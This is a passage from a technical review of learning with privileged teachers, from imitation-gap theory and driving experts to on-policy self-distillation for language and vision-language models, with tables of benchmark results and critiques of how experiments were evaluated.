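If the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and 1, an ideal imitator loses at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. An error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps therefore reduces the total reward by at most 0.2. A real student can lose more if its memory holds only the last few observations. The bound can also overstate the loss, because confusing two states does no harm if the teacher does the same thing in both.

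When the decodability error is zero, imitation is provably more efficient than learning without the hidden state. If the last L observations and actions always reveal the state, an algorithm without access to the hidden state in training may need on the order of A^L samples in the worst case, where A is the number of possible actions (about a million for A = 4 and L = 10). Cai and colleagues proved that with a privileged teacher, the number of samples and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, however large L is. They also showed that imitation can miss near-optimal policies when the observations are informative but do not determine the state, and they used privileged critics for those problems.

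### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, using a two-legged walker that had to run and a dog and a humanoid that had to walk. The teacher received the exact state, including all velocities, while the students received the last three images.

Networks trained to recover the state from these images were far from perfect. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, the error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow but 0.82 for how fast the left ankle was turning. Some of this error may come from imperfect training rather than from the images.

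Imitation worked well despite these errors. When the bodies moved predictably, DAgger achieved the highest reward on all three tasks. It also took less computing time than reinforcement learning from images, even when Song and colleagues counted the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on the walker.

They then added random motor noise to every action of the humanoid and the dog. Reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Giving the students more images took more computing time. It sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

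One possible explanation comes from a simplified mathematical model in which each observation identifies the hidden state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If movements are predictable, an early observation still helps to identify the current state, because the student can calculate the effects of its actions since then. The decodability error then shrinks exponentially with time, and the total loss it causes is at most proportional to δ, however long the task lasts.

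Random changes in the state make old observations less useful. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state at random at every step, so past observations contain no information about the current state. If the student misreads 2% of its observations, it makes at least one mistake in 87% of 100-step attempts.

Reinforcement learning can find the best action under this uncertainty, though it cannot remove the uncertainty itself. Suppose an image leaves a 90% chance of state A and a 10% chance of state B, and each state has one correct action, which gives a reward of 1, while any other action gives 0. An imitator that matches the teacher's average takes the action for A 90% of the time and the action for B 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A policy trained on the reward learns to take the action for A every time, which gives an average reward of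 0.9.

### Teachers trained with motor noise

Song and colleagues trained teachers at five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and used each to train students in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some of the teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at the students' own level of 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog. These teachers' actions were also easier to predict from the images.

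A teacher with unreliable movements has to leave a safety margin when choosing actions, which can make its choices in similar states more alike. Suppose any action from 0 to 10 works in one state, and any action from 1 to 11 works in a similar one. A precise teacher might choose 0 in the first state and 11 in the second, so a student that confuses the states fails. If noise can shift each action by up to 4, the teacher has to choose between 4 and 6 in the first state and between 5 and 7 in the second. These choices are all within the range that works in both states.

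Too much noise can leave the teacher with no safe action in some states, so its choices may become harder to predict again. The benefit also disappeared when the student's environment had no motor noise. In that case, the best teacher to copy was the one trained without noise.

### Switching between imitation and reward

If a reward is available in training, the student can learn from it in the states where it cannot copy the teacher. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, finds these states with an auxiliary policy, which receives the student's observations and learns only by imitation. If even this policy cannot match the teacher in some state, the teacher is probably using information that the student lacks. The method gives imitation the weight

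w(s) = e^(−αd(s)),

where d(s) is the KL divergence between the actions of the teacher and the auxiliary policy in state s, and α controls how quickly the weight falls. The student then minimises the average of

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement learning loss.

In the lighthouse, d is log 2 ≈ 0.69 until the student has seen an end of the line. With α = 4, for example, w is 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from the reward. Once it has seen an end, the auxiliary policy matches the teacher, w rises to 1, and the student learns by imitation.

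On the task with four doors, ADVISOR earned a reward of 1, the best possible result for a student. Pure imitation earned −0.59, reinforcement learning 0, and the best standard combination of the two −0.17. Weihs and colleagues designed this task to have a large imitation gap, so results on ordinary tasks are more informative.

In one such task, the agent had to navigate to given coordinates in realistic simulated buildings. ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared to 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. In another task, the agent had to find a named kind of object. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded about twice as often as reinforcement learning (22.7% against 11.1%), but by the end reinforcement learning was slightly ahead, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

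### Exploring without a reward signal

ADVISOR cannot help if there are demonstrations but no measured reward. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a version of a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives −100. The agent can first listen for the tiger, for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the gold is and never listens, so an imitator opens a door at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens first gets 9.

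The demonstrations don't show how much reward an agent loses by listening, so the designer has to supply this information. The Bayesian method first infers which rewards would explain the choices of an expert who knew the hidden state. The designer then specifies which actions are safe ways to explore and gives their reward as a fraction k of the highest reward. Finally, the method trains a policy that maximises expected reward under these assumptions while updating its beliefs about the hidden state as it acts.

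In experiments where listening was sometimes misleading, a higher k made the agent listen more often before choosing, and it found the gold more often. But at k = 1, listening was as good as finding the gold, so the agent never opened a door. In a larger maze with image observations, an agent with a suitable k performed about as well as one trained with a handwritten reward. Without any assumption about the penalty for listening, the agent chose its first door at random.

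The method therefore replaces the measured reward with the designer's judgment. In the experiments, the method also had access to the exact probabilities of the hidden states, which a practical system would have to learn.

### An expert with fewer privileges

Engineers can also narrow the gap by changing the teacher. Weihs and colleagues trained students in a two-dimensional lighthouse environment to imitate teachers that could see different distances. Students performed almost optimally when the teacher saw as far as they did, but much worse when it saw slightly farther.

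Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, applied this idea to driving in CARLA. They identified three asymmetries between the usual programmed expert and its student:

- **Visibility:** the expert reacted to road users that the student's sensors could not detect. The new expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view, allowing for the weather and time of day.
- **Uncertainty:** the expert knew the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it could drive with very small safety margins. The new expert brakes for visible hazards nearby, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning.
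- **Intent:** the expert followed a detailed route, but the student received only one target point. It often steered straight for that point, even through obstacles. The new student receives the previous, current and next target points, and they enter the network earlier, where it can combine them with what the sensors detect.

The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Longest6 v2 routes are about 2 km long, and Bench2Drive routes are about 150 m. Each row includes the changes above it, except the last, which gives the new expert's own score.

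| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and student | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert with fewer privileges | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, wider camera view and radar | 62 | 95.2 |
| New expert | 73 | 96.8 |

Reducing the expert's privileges raised the student's score on the long routes by about half, with the same network and amount of data. Both the old and new experts scored 73 on these routes, so the gain did not come from a better driver. The changes for the third asymmetry give the student more information instead of taking it from the expert.

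On routes averaging 12 km in a town absent from training, the final student had a distance-adjusted score of 4.0, while the original expert scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between student and expert on the other routes to behaviour cloning, which does not teach the student to recover after leaving the route. They suggest trying DAgger or reinforcement learning next.

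### Teachers that use only shared information

Nguyen and colleagues had to decide by hand which information to remove. Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, learns this during training. One encoder network turns the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the student's. Training makes the two lists similar if they come from the same moment and different if they come from different moments. As with the paired tissue images, this encourages the encoders to keep only what both inputs share.

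The teacher's policy receives only the teacher's encoded list and is trained by reinforcement learning. In deployment, the same policy receives the student's list instead, so the student needs no separate imitation stage.

The reward must not influence the encoders, because it would train the teacher's encoder to pass on useful private information, and the policy would stop working with the student's list. Mammadov and colleagues confirmed this on a task called Corners, where the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher is given its location. When the reward updated the encoders, the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%. With the normal method, a network trained to predict the goal's corner from the teacher's encoded list was right 25.4% of the time, which is about chance. It could still predict the agent's position perfectly.

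The table compares students on four simulated tasks. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to find obstacles. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task, and QuarterCheetah is a running task with partly masked images. The last column gives the total reward, and the others give the success rate in percent. SITT, an earlier method, penalises the teacher for actions the student cannot match.

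| Training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | 12 | 28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 38 | 15 | 84 | −484 |
| SITT | 37 | 74 | 49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 100 | 100 | 98 | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100 | 100 | 78 | 1,824 |

When students received the same information as the teacher, the other imitation methods matched or nearly matched its performance, so their failures in the table come mainly from the missing information. SITT narrowed the gap between teacher and student partly by making the teacher worse. On QuarterCheetah, its teacher scored 963, compared to 2,187 for an unrestricted teacher and 2,628 for RAIL's teacher.

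Reinforcement learning without a teacher also solved the two simplest tasks, so RAIL's advantage over it appears only on the two harder ones. Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the encoders remove all private information. The method also needs teacher and student observations from the same moments.

The trained encoders can also be reused for new tasks. In one test, Mammadov and colleagues moved the goals in Corners from the corners to the sides, kept the encoders fixed, and trained a new policy using only the teacher's observations. The new policy worked with the student's encoder without further training. In three such tests, the new policies did at least as well as reinforcement learning from the student's observations, although the environment and sensors stayed the same.

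## Language models taught by copies that see the solution

DAgger needs a teacher that can label any situation the student reaches. For a language model, that teacher can be a copy of the model that also receives the solution to the problem. This method, called on-policy self-distillation, trains on the student's own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, but provides a target for every token instead of one score per attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the student learns anything from the solution.

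### A target for every token of the attempt

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied the method to mathematics problems with worked solutions. Training on one problem takes four steps:

1. The student receives the problem x and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, the worked solution z and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. The algorithm appends the student's attempt to the teacher's prompt and records the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position.
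3. The algorithm records the student's probabilities at the same positions.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

For an attempt a with N tokens, the loss is

loss = (1/N) Σ_n KL(p_T(· | x, z, a_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, a_<n)),

where a_<n is the part of the attempt before token n, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities.

Suppose only three next tokens are plausible at some position: "so", "wait" and "6". The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Their terms in the KL divergence are 0.236, −0.110 and 0, for a total of 0.126. The update changes each token's raw score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the score rises for "so", falls for "wait" and stays the same for "6".

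Zhao and colleagues found that words of style, such as "maybe" and "wait", dominated this loss. In the smallest model, the average divergence was 0.85 at these words and 0.14 at mathematical terms. They therefore limit each token's term to a threshold τ:

clipped loss at position n = Σ_v min(p_T(v) log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)), τ),

where v runs over the vocabulary. With τ = 0.05, the term for "so" counts as 0.05 instead of 0.236. Without clipping, the smallest model's accuracy deteriorated during training.

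The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). "Best" means the highest score during training, chosen separately for each competition, which favours both methods.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
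| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The gain is large only for the smallest model, but training takes little compute. Self-distillation used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, a total limit 125 times as high. More than half of the GRPO batches soon had no variation in reward, so they gave the model nothing to learn from. Continuing self-distillation beyond 100 steps could make accuracy collapse, and Zhao and colleagues expect the teacher to be useless on problems whose solutions the model cannot follow.

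The teacher in this experiment had another advantage besides the solution. Qwen3 models can write a long passage of reasoning before the answer (thinking mode) or skip it (direct mode). The student wrote its training attempts in direct mode, but the teacher's prompt switched thinking mode on. An improvement could therefore come from the solution, the thinking mode or both.

### Learning from a stronger agent's actions

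Developers often want a small model to learn from a stronger commercial one. Some providers hide the stronger model's reasoning but show its actions, such as search and booking commands. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses these actions as the privileged information z in a method called π-Distill.

In Zhao and colleagues' method the student writes the attempts. In π-Distill the teacher writes them, because a small model working alone rarely completes a long task and so rarely earns a reward. Teacher and student are the same network with the same parameters, and only the teacher's prompt contains the actions. For an attempt o with reward R, training maximises αJ_T + (1 − α)J_S, where

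J_T = average of R − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S),

J_S = average of (π_S(o)/π_T(o)) R − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S).

Both averages are over the teacher's attempts. Updates from J_T treat the student's probabilities as fixed, and updates from J_S treat the teacher's as fixed. The ratio in J_S corrects for using attempts written by the teacher instead of the student. If the teacher was twice as likely as the student to write an attempt, its reward is halved.

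J_T trains the model to use the actions, while the KL term keeps the teacher's behaviour close to what the student might do. This matters for the imitation gap because a teacher whose prompt contains a customer's order number could enter it without looking it up, but a student without that prompt could not.

Penaloza and colleagues collected successful attempts by DeepSeek V3.1 on two benchmarks. In TravelPlanner, the agent has to plan a trip that satisfies a list of constraints. τ-Bench simulates customer service, and the agent has to question a customer and use a shop's or an airline's software. For τ-Bench, they trained only on the shop's tasks. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rate in percent on tasks not used in training, averaged over three runs.

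| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench, shop | τ-Bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| Self-distillation with a reward | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, student objective only (α = 0) | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
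| π-Distill, both objectives (α = 0.5) | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only (α = 1) | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

π-Distill outperformed fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning, which a commercial provider might not reveal. On TravelPlanner it nearly reached DeepSeek's own score of 45.0%, but on the τ-Bench shop tasks DeepSeek scored 51.3%. The airline scores come from only 50 tasks, and their standard deviation over the three runs was as high as six points, so they do not establish an order.

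Setting α = 1 works even though it never trains the student directly, because the student and teacher share parameters. It can fail if the teacher learns to ignore the actions early in training and so becomes identical to the student. Training on both objectives was the most reliable choice, coming last in only one of 16 comparisons.

The content of z also affected the results. Penaloza and colleagues tried full commands, command names without their arguments, and hints that the small model wrote after reading a successful attempt. The further z moved the teacher's behaviour from the student's, the worse π-Distill generally did. With only the student objective, command names worked best on τ-Bench. Self-distillation with a reward often did better with the full commands.

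### Successful attempts and error messages

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither worked solutions nor a stronger model. The student makes several attempts at a problem. The teacher receives a successful attempt, together with any error messages from running the student's code, and provides targets for the student's attempts. SDPO uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), and only for the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability.

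Hübotter and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate than GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. But Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that Hübotter's team trained on half of the unit tests for every problem, then evaluated on the same problems with all the tests. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half of the problems out of training. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 steps, averaged over four runs.

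| Model | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems, same tests | SDPO, training problems, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +23.1 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +22.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +18.3 | +16.7 |

After SDPO, the model's programs for training problems mostly passed new tests as well, so it had not simply learned to satisfy particular tests, but what it learned did not help with other problems. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which suggests memorisation. The models learned faster with SDPO at the start, but on the training problems both Qwen models did better with GRPO after about 160 steps, whereas the original comparison stopped at about 80.

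Across four sciences and software tool use, training Qwen3-8B with SDPO raised its average accuracy on the subject it trained on from 49.6% to 66.1%. Training with GRPO instead raised it to 67.0%. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared each method's initial update with the direction that would most quickly raise the reward on unseen problems. For Qwen3-8B on programming, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for the opposite) was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. This fits the accuracy results, but the measure applies only to a small step from the untrained model. On mathematics, Zhao and colleagues' method also had a negative similarity (−0.16), even though the same kind of training raised accuracy in direct mode from 19% to 33%.

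### Training without a solution

To test what the solution contributes, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, prepared six versions of the privileged information for 5,319 mathematics problems. All six versions end with the same correct answer but include different amounts of the reasoning. As in the original method, the student wrote its attempts in direct mode and the teacher used thinking mode.

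The table shows how many points Qwen3-1.7B gained on 384 test problems after 100 training steps. The model answered in thinking mode, where it was right about 80% of the time before this training.

| Privileged information | Average length in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 |
| Answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central method and answer | 76 | 2.2 |
| Ordered steps and answer | 284 | 2.8 |
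| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.4 |

Training without any solution produces more than half of the largest gain. The polished solution adds 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.4, but this is no longer significant after correcting for the six versions tested. The complete reasoning is over nine times as long as the polished solution and adds less. On the three competitions after 50 steps, the complete reasoning gave an average gain of 2.3 points, compared with about 4.1 for training without a solution.

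A teacher without the solution still differs from the student because it uses thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training makes the model's existing reasoning ability easier to reach, since both modes use the same parameters. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the solution and the teacher's mode separately, but always trained the student in direct mode. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions.

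| Teacher's mode and extra text | Tested in thinking mode | Tested in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking, correct solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking, no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking, another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Direct, correct solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Direct, no solution | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Direct, another problem's solution | 64.9 | 19.1 |

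Accuracy in direct mode rose only when the teacher used thinking mode, and it rose most when that teacher had not seen the solution. Students trained by a thinking teacher had begun to think in direct mode. Their responses were about three to six times as long as the untrained model's, and up to 70% of them contained the marker that ends a thinking passage, although no such passage was open.

In thinking mode every version gained one or two points, so that test cannot distinguish between the explanations. A gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that the content of the privileged information matters, as in the experiment where Provodin and colleagues replaced z with zeros.

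The content of the text still seems to matter somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the text in two of their versions with text of equal length from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points each time, though each comparison used a single training run. At step 50, SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, scored 2.0 points higher when trained with the complete reasoning than when trained without a solution. By step 100, however, training had lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model, and the complete reasoning only made the drop smaller.

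### Wrong solutions and unrelated solutions

If the solution does help, it may not have to be right. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) had a larger model solve each training problem three times and kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. They trained 4-billion-parameter models using either the right or the wrong solutions to these problems. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on three text benchmarks and five benchmarks with images.

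| Training | Solutions | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | larger model's, right | −5.7 | +2.1 |
| Fine-tuning | larger model's, wrong | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Self-distillation | larger model's, right | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| Self-distillation | larger model's, wrong | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Self-distillation | model's own, right | +0.8 | +1.0 |

Self-distillation worked nearly as well with wrong solutions as with right ones, and the source of the solutions mattered more than their correctness. On image problems that the larger model could solve and the small one could not, self-distillation added 11.8 points with right solutions and 11.1 with wrong ones. Fine-tuning added 5.3 points with right solutions and 2.1 with wrong ones.

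To explain this, Radevski and colleagues measured the teacher's targets on 500 problems before training. They computed the direction in which each solution would move the student's probabilities and compared it with the direction from a correct solution. For image problems, the cosine similarity was 0.77 with a second correct solution and 0.72 with a wrong one. Changing only the final answer in a correct solution gave a similarity of 0.98. The tokens that state the answer are a small part of an attempt, and 69% of attempts reached the 1,024-token limit before stating one. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the student to write both the wrong steps and the wrong answer.

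These wrong solutions were probably close to correct, because the larger model had also solved every problem. The result therefore does not extend to problems that the larger model cannot solve.

The effect of an unrelated solution was much less similar to that of a right solution. For image problems, it moved the student's probabilities about a quarter as strongly (a KL divergence of 0.04 instead of 0.15), with a cosine similarity of 0.34. For text problems, the strength was about half and the similarity 0.63. The image experiments did not use thinking mode, so the teacher differed from the student only in seeing the solution. In the text experiments, the teacher used thinking mode, which can produce similar targets whatever the solution is. Radevski and colleagues did not train a student with unrelated solutions, so their measurements do not show how such a student would have performed.

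Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, giving the teacher a different problem with its solution and stating in the prompt that it was not a hint. With Qwen3-8B in direct mode throughout, average accuracy on the three competitions was 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the correct solutions and 41.4% after training with unrelated ones. In a test on algebra, examples from other areas of mathematics helped about as much as algebra examples, but physics examples lowered accuracy and often made the model repeat itself endlessly.

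### Moving away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that students improved while their distance from the teacher grew. They kept both student and teacher in direct mode. Without clipping, the KL divergence between them fell as intended, but so did accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B went from 14.8% to about 9.4% on AIME 2024, and its average response shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens. With a clipping threshold of 10⁻⁷, the KL divergence rose. Qwen3-8B's accuracy increased from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its average response grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens.

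The clipped loss explains how this can happen. Once a token's term reaches the threshold, it is constant and no longer contributes to the update. He and colleagues proved that the remaining terms give the same update as an ordinary KL loss with a different target,

r(v) = p_T(v) + C p_S(v) for unclipped tokens,

r(v) = C p_S(v) for clipped tokens,

where C is the teacher's total probability for the clipped tokens. Since C is less than 1 whenever any unclipped token has some probability, the target for every clipped token is below the student's current probability. Yet these are the tokens whose probability the teacher would raise most.

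In the earlier example with τ = 0.05, only "so" is clipped, and C = 0.7. The target for "so" is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is below both the student's probability of 0.5 and the teacher's of 0.7. The targets for "wait" and "6" are 0.31 and 0.34. Clipping reverses the direction of the update for "so" and "wait", and it raises the probability of "6", to which the teacher and student gave the same probability. At a threshold of 10⁻⁷, nearly every token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does is clipped.

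He and colleagues then moved the student away on purpose, with the target

r(v) ∝ p_S(v) (p_S(v)/p_T(v))^n.

For n = 1, the example gives 0.25 for "so", 0.62 for "wait" and 0.14 for "6". A teacher with a worked solution lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" because it has less need to reconsider. Moving the student away from this teacher therefore makes the student reconsider more. With n = 1, responses grew so quickly that by step 60 they all reached the 32,000-token limit and accuracy fell to zero. Setting n = 0.1 worked better. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks in direct mode.

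| Model | Untrained | Clipped self-distillation | Moved away from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 51.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 62.2 | 76.4 |

The gains hardly depended on whether the solution matched the problem. With solutions to other problems and n = 1, the three models reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% on AIME 2024 after 30 steps. When the matching solution and one to another problem both clearly changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time.

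Switching thinking mode on would probably have produced most of this improvement without the training. After He and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% on AIME 2024 in direct mode, while Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% for the untrained model in thinking mode. The two smaller trained models scored 8 to 10 points lower in direct mode than their untrained versions did in thinking mode. He and colleagues did not test their trained models in thinking mode, so the experiments do not establish whether moving away from a teacher can raise a model's best performance.

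### Why the experiments disagree

The studies conflict even when their settings look alike. Three groups trained and tested Qwen3-8B in direct mode, using a direct-mode teacher that had the correct solution. On AIME 2024, the model's score stayed at 27% for Adhinarta and colleagues, but rose from 28% to 45% for Ichihara and colleagues and from 26% to 50% for He and colleagues.

Clipping is a likely cause. The threshold of 10⁻⁷ used by He and colleagues is far below the 0.05 used by Zhang and colleagues and by Radevski and colleagues, and it pushes the student away from the teacher at many more tokens. Radevski and colleagues found that training on text is "extremely" sensitive to this setting. If a paper reports a gain from clipped self-distillation but doesn't measure the distance between student and teacher, the student may not have followed the teacher at all.

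In training, He and colleagues also let the student write 8,192 tokens, compared with 1,024 in Zhao and colleagues' method. Their loss therefore covered the later stages of a long solution, where the student might check its work or stop.

Thinking mode explains other differences. A student in direct mode can improve by learning from a teacher in thinking mode, even if the teacher sees no solution. A student that already thinks has less to gain from this. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same problems, teacher and solutions but let the student write long attempts in thinking mode, training made the student worse instead of better in both model families. The training loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a short attempt but only the start of a long one. Extending it to 4,096 tokens gave no clear improvement.

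The loss of words such as "wait" may not explain the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged these words in both short and long attempts. Excluding them from the training loss in short attempts barely changed how often the student used them.

Response length does not explain all of the results either. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the teacher received only an answer that matched the student's own. Training Qwen3-1.7B to move away from this teacher lengthened its responses to the limit, but its best accuracy on AIME 2024 was only 16.3%, compared with 39.6% when it moved away from a teacher with full solutions. Ichihara and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model was more accurate after training with unrelated solutions than with correct ones, and its responses were shorter.

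Two results are harder to reconcile. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher that used the same direct mode as the student and saw no extra text, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. In Adhinarta and colleagues' version of this control, the same model stayed within a few points of the other versions. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, which could hide a later collapse. With identical prompts, the teacher and student would start with identical probabilities and a loss of zero, so small differences in the prompts or in processing may have had large effects.

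The best evidence that students can learn from a solution's content is Radevski and colleagues' experiment with images, which used neither thinking mode nor clipping. Solutions from a larger model produced a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 1.0 from the smaller model's own correct solutions. For text problems in thinking mode, the evidence suggests that the solution matters less, because training without one produces most of the same gain. None of these controls applies to π-Distill, where the privileged actions help the teacher complete tasks and earn rewards that the student would seldom earn alone.

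### A teacher that never has to look

Privileged information can also be an enlarged crop of an image. A vision-language model often misses a small detail in a large photograph, such as the lettering on a distant sign, but reads it correctly in the crop. Vision-OPD, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives the crop to the teacher and the whole photograph to the student. The student generates answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them.

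*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a crop of the image that the student sees. The crop contains no additional pixels, but the relevant detail takes up a median of 68% of the teacher's visual tokens, compared with 1.1% of the student's. This difference alone raised the untrained model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%.

If the student's representation of the photograph lacks the detail, the student can at best learn the teacher's average answer over the photographs it cannot tell apart, as with the hundred identical patients. Because the teacher's confidence does not depend on the detail, the student can copy that confidence without being able to copy the right answer. The teacher also never demonstrates how to find the detail, just as the lighthouse teacher walks straight to the goal without searching.

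Dai and colleagues observed both effects in four published methods of this kind. The untrained model used its built-in zoom tool on every question. After distillation, the students answered "yes" to false claims about images much more often and used the tool much less. They did worse when they were free to use the tool than they did without it. The table compares 4-billion-parameter models. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives percentage points.

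| Model | Accuracy on six benchmarks | "Yes" to false claims | Questions with zooming | Effect of the zoom tool on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.5 | 35.1 | 100 | +9.5 |
| Vision-OPD | 76.8 | 52.5 | 49.7 | −6.3 |
| VAD | 79.1 | 61.0 | 58.7 | −2.1 |
| OPD-V | 77.4 | 62.8 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| OPD-Aha | 80.5 | 49.2 | 22.8 | −2.4 |
| LEAP | 82.2 | 45.3 | 87.3 | +0.8 |

LEAP is Dai and colleagues' remedy. A student cannot obtain a worked solution in deployment, but it can obtain the crop by zooming in on the right part of its own image. LEAP therefore trains three decisions separately:

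- **When to look:** the student answers each training question several times without zooming. Training makes zooming more likely on the questions it fails more often than its current tendency to zoom would predict, and less likely on the others.
- **Where to look:** the student proposes regions of the image, and the reward is their intersection over union with the box that defined the teacher's crop. Unnecessary extra calls to the tool cost a small penalty.
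- **What to answer:** the student learns from a teacher that receives the crop, but the target emphasises what the crop changes.

The target for the answer comes from OPD-Aha. It is proportional to p⁺(p⁺/p⁰)^β, where p⁺ is the teacher's probability with the crop and p⁰ is its probability with a blank image. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the crop raises the probability of "red" from 0.6 to 0.8. With β = 4, the setting for the smaller model, the target for "red" is 0.995. An answer that is just as probable with a blank image gets no such boost.

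In deployment, the first token determines whether the student zooms. When the student zooms, it answers from both the whole image and the enlarged region. On ZoomBench, a test of small details, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% when it found the regions itself and 69.5% when given the correct ones. Vision-OPD scored 59.8% without zooming. With 9-billion-parameter models, LEAP averaged 82.6% over the six benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for Vision-OPD and 81.8% for OPD-Aha.

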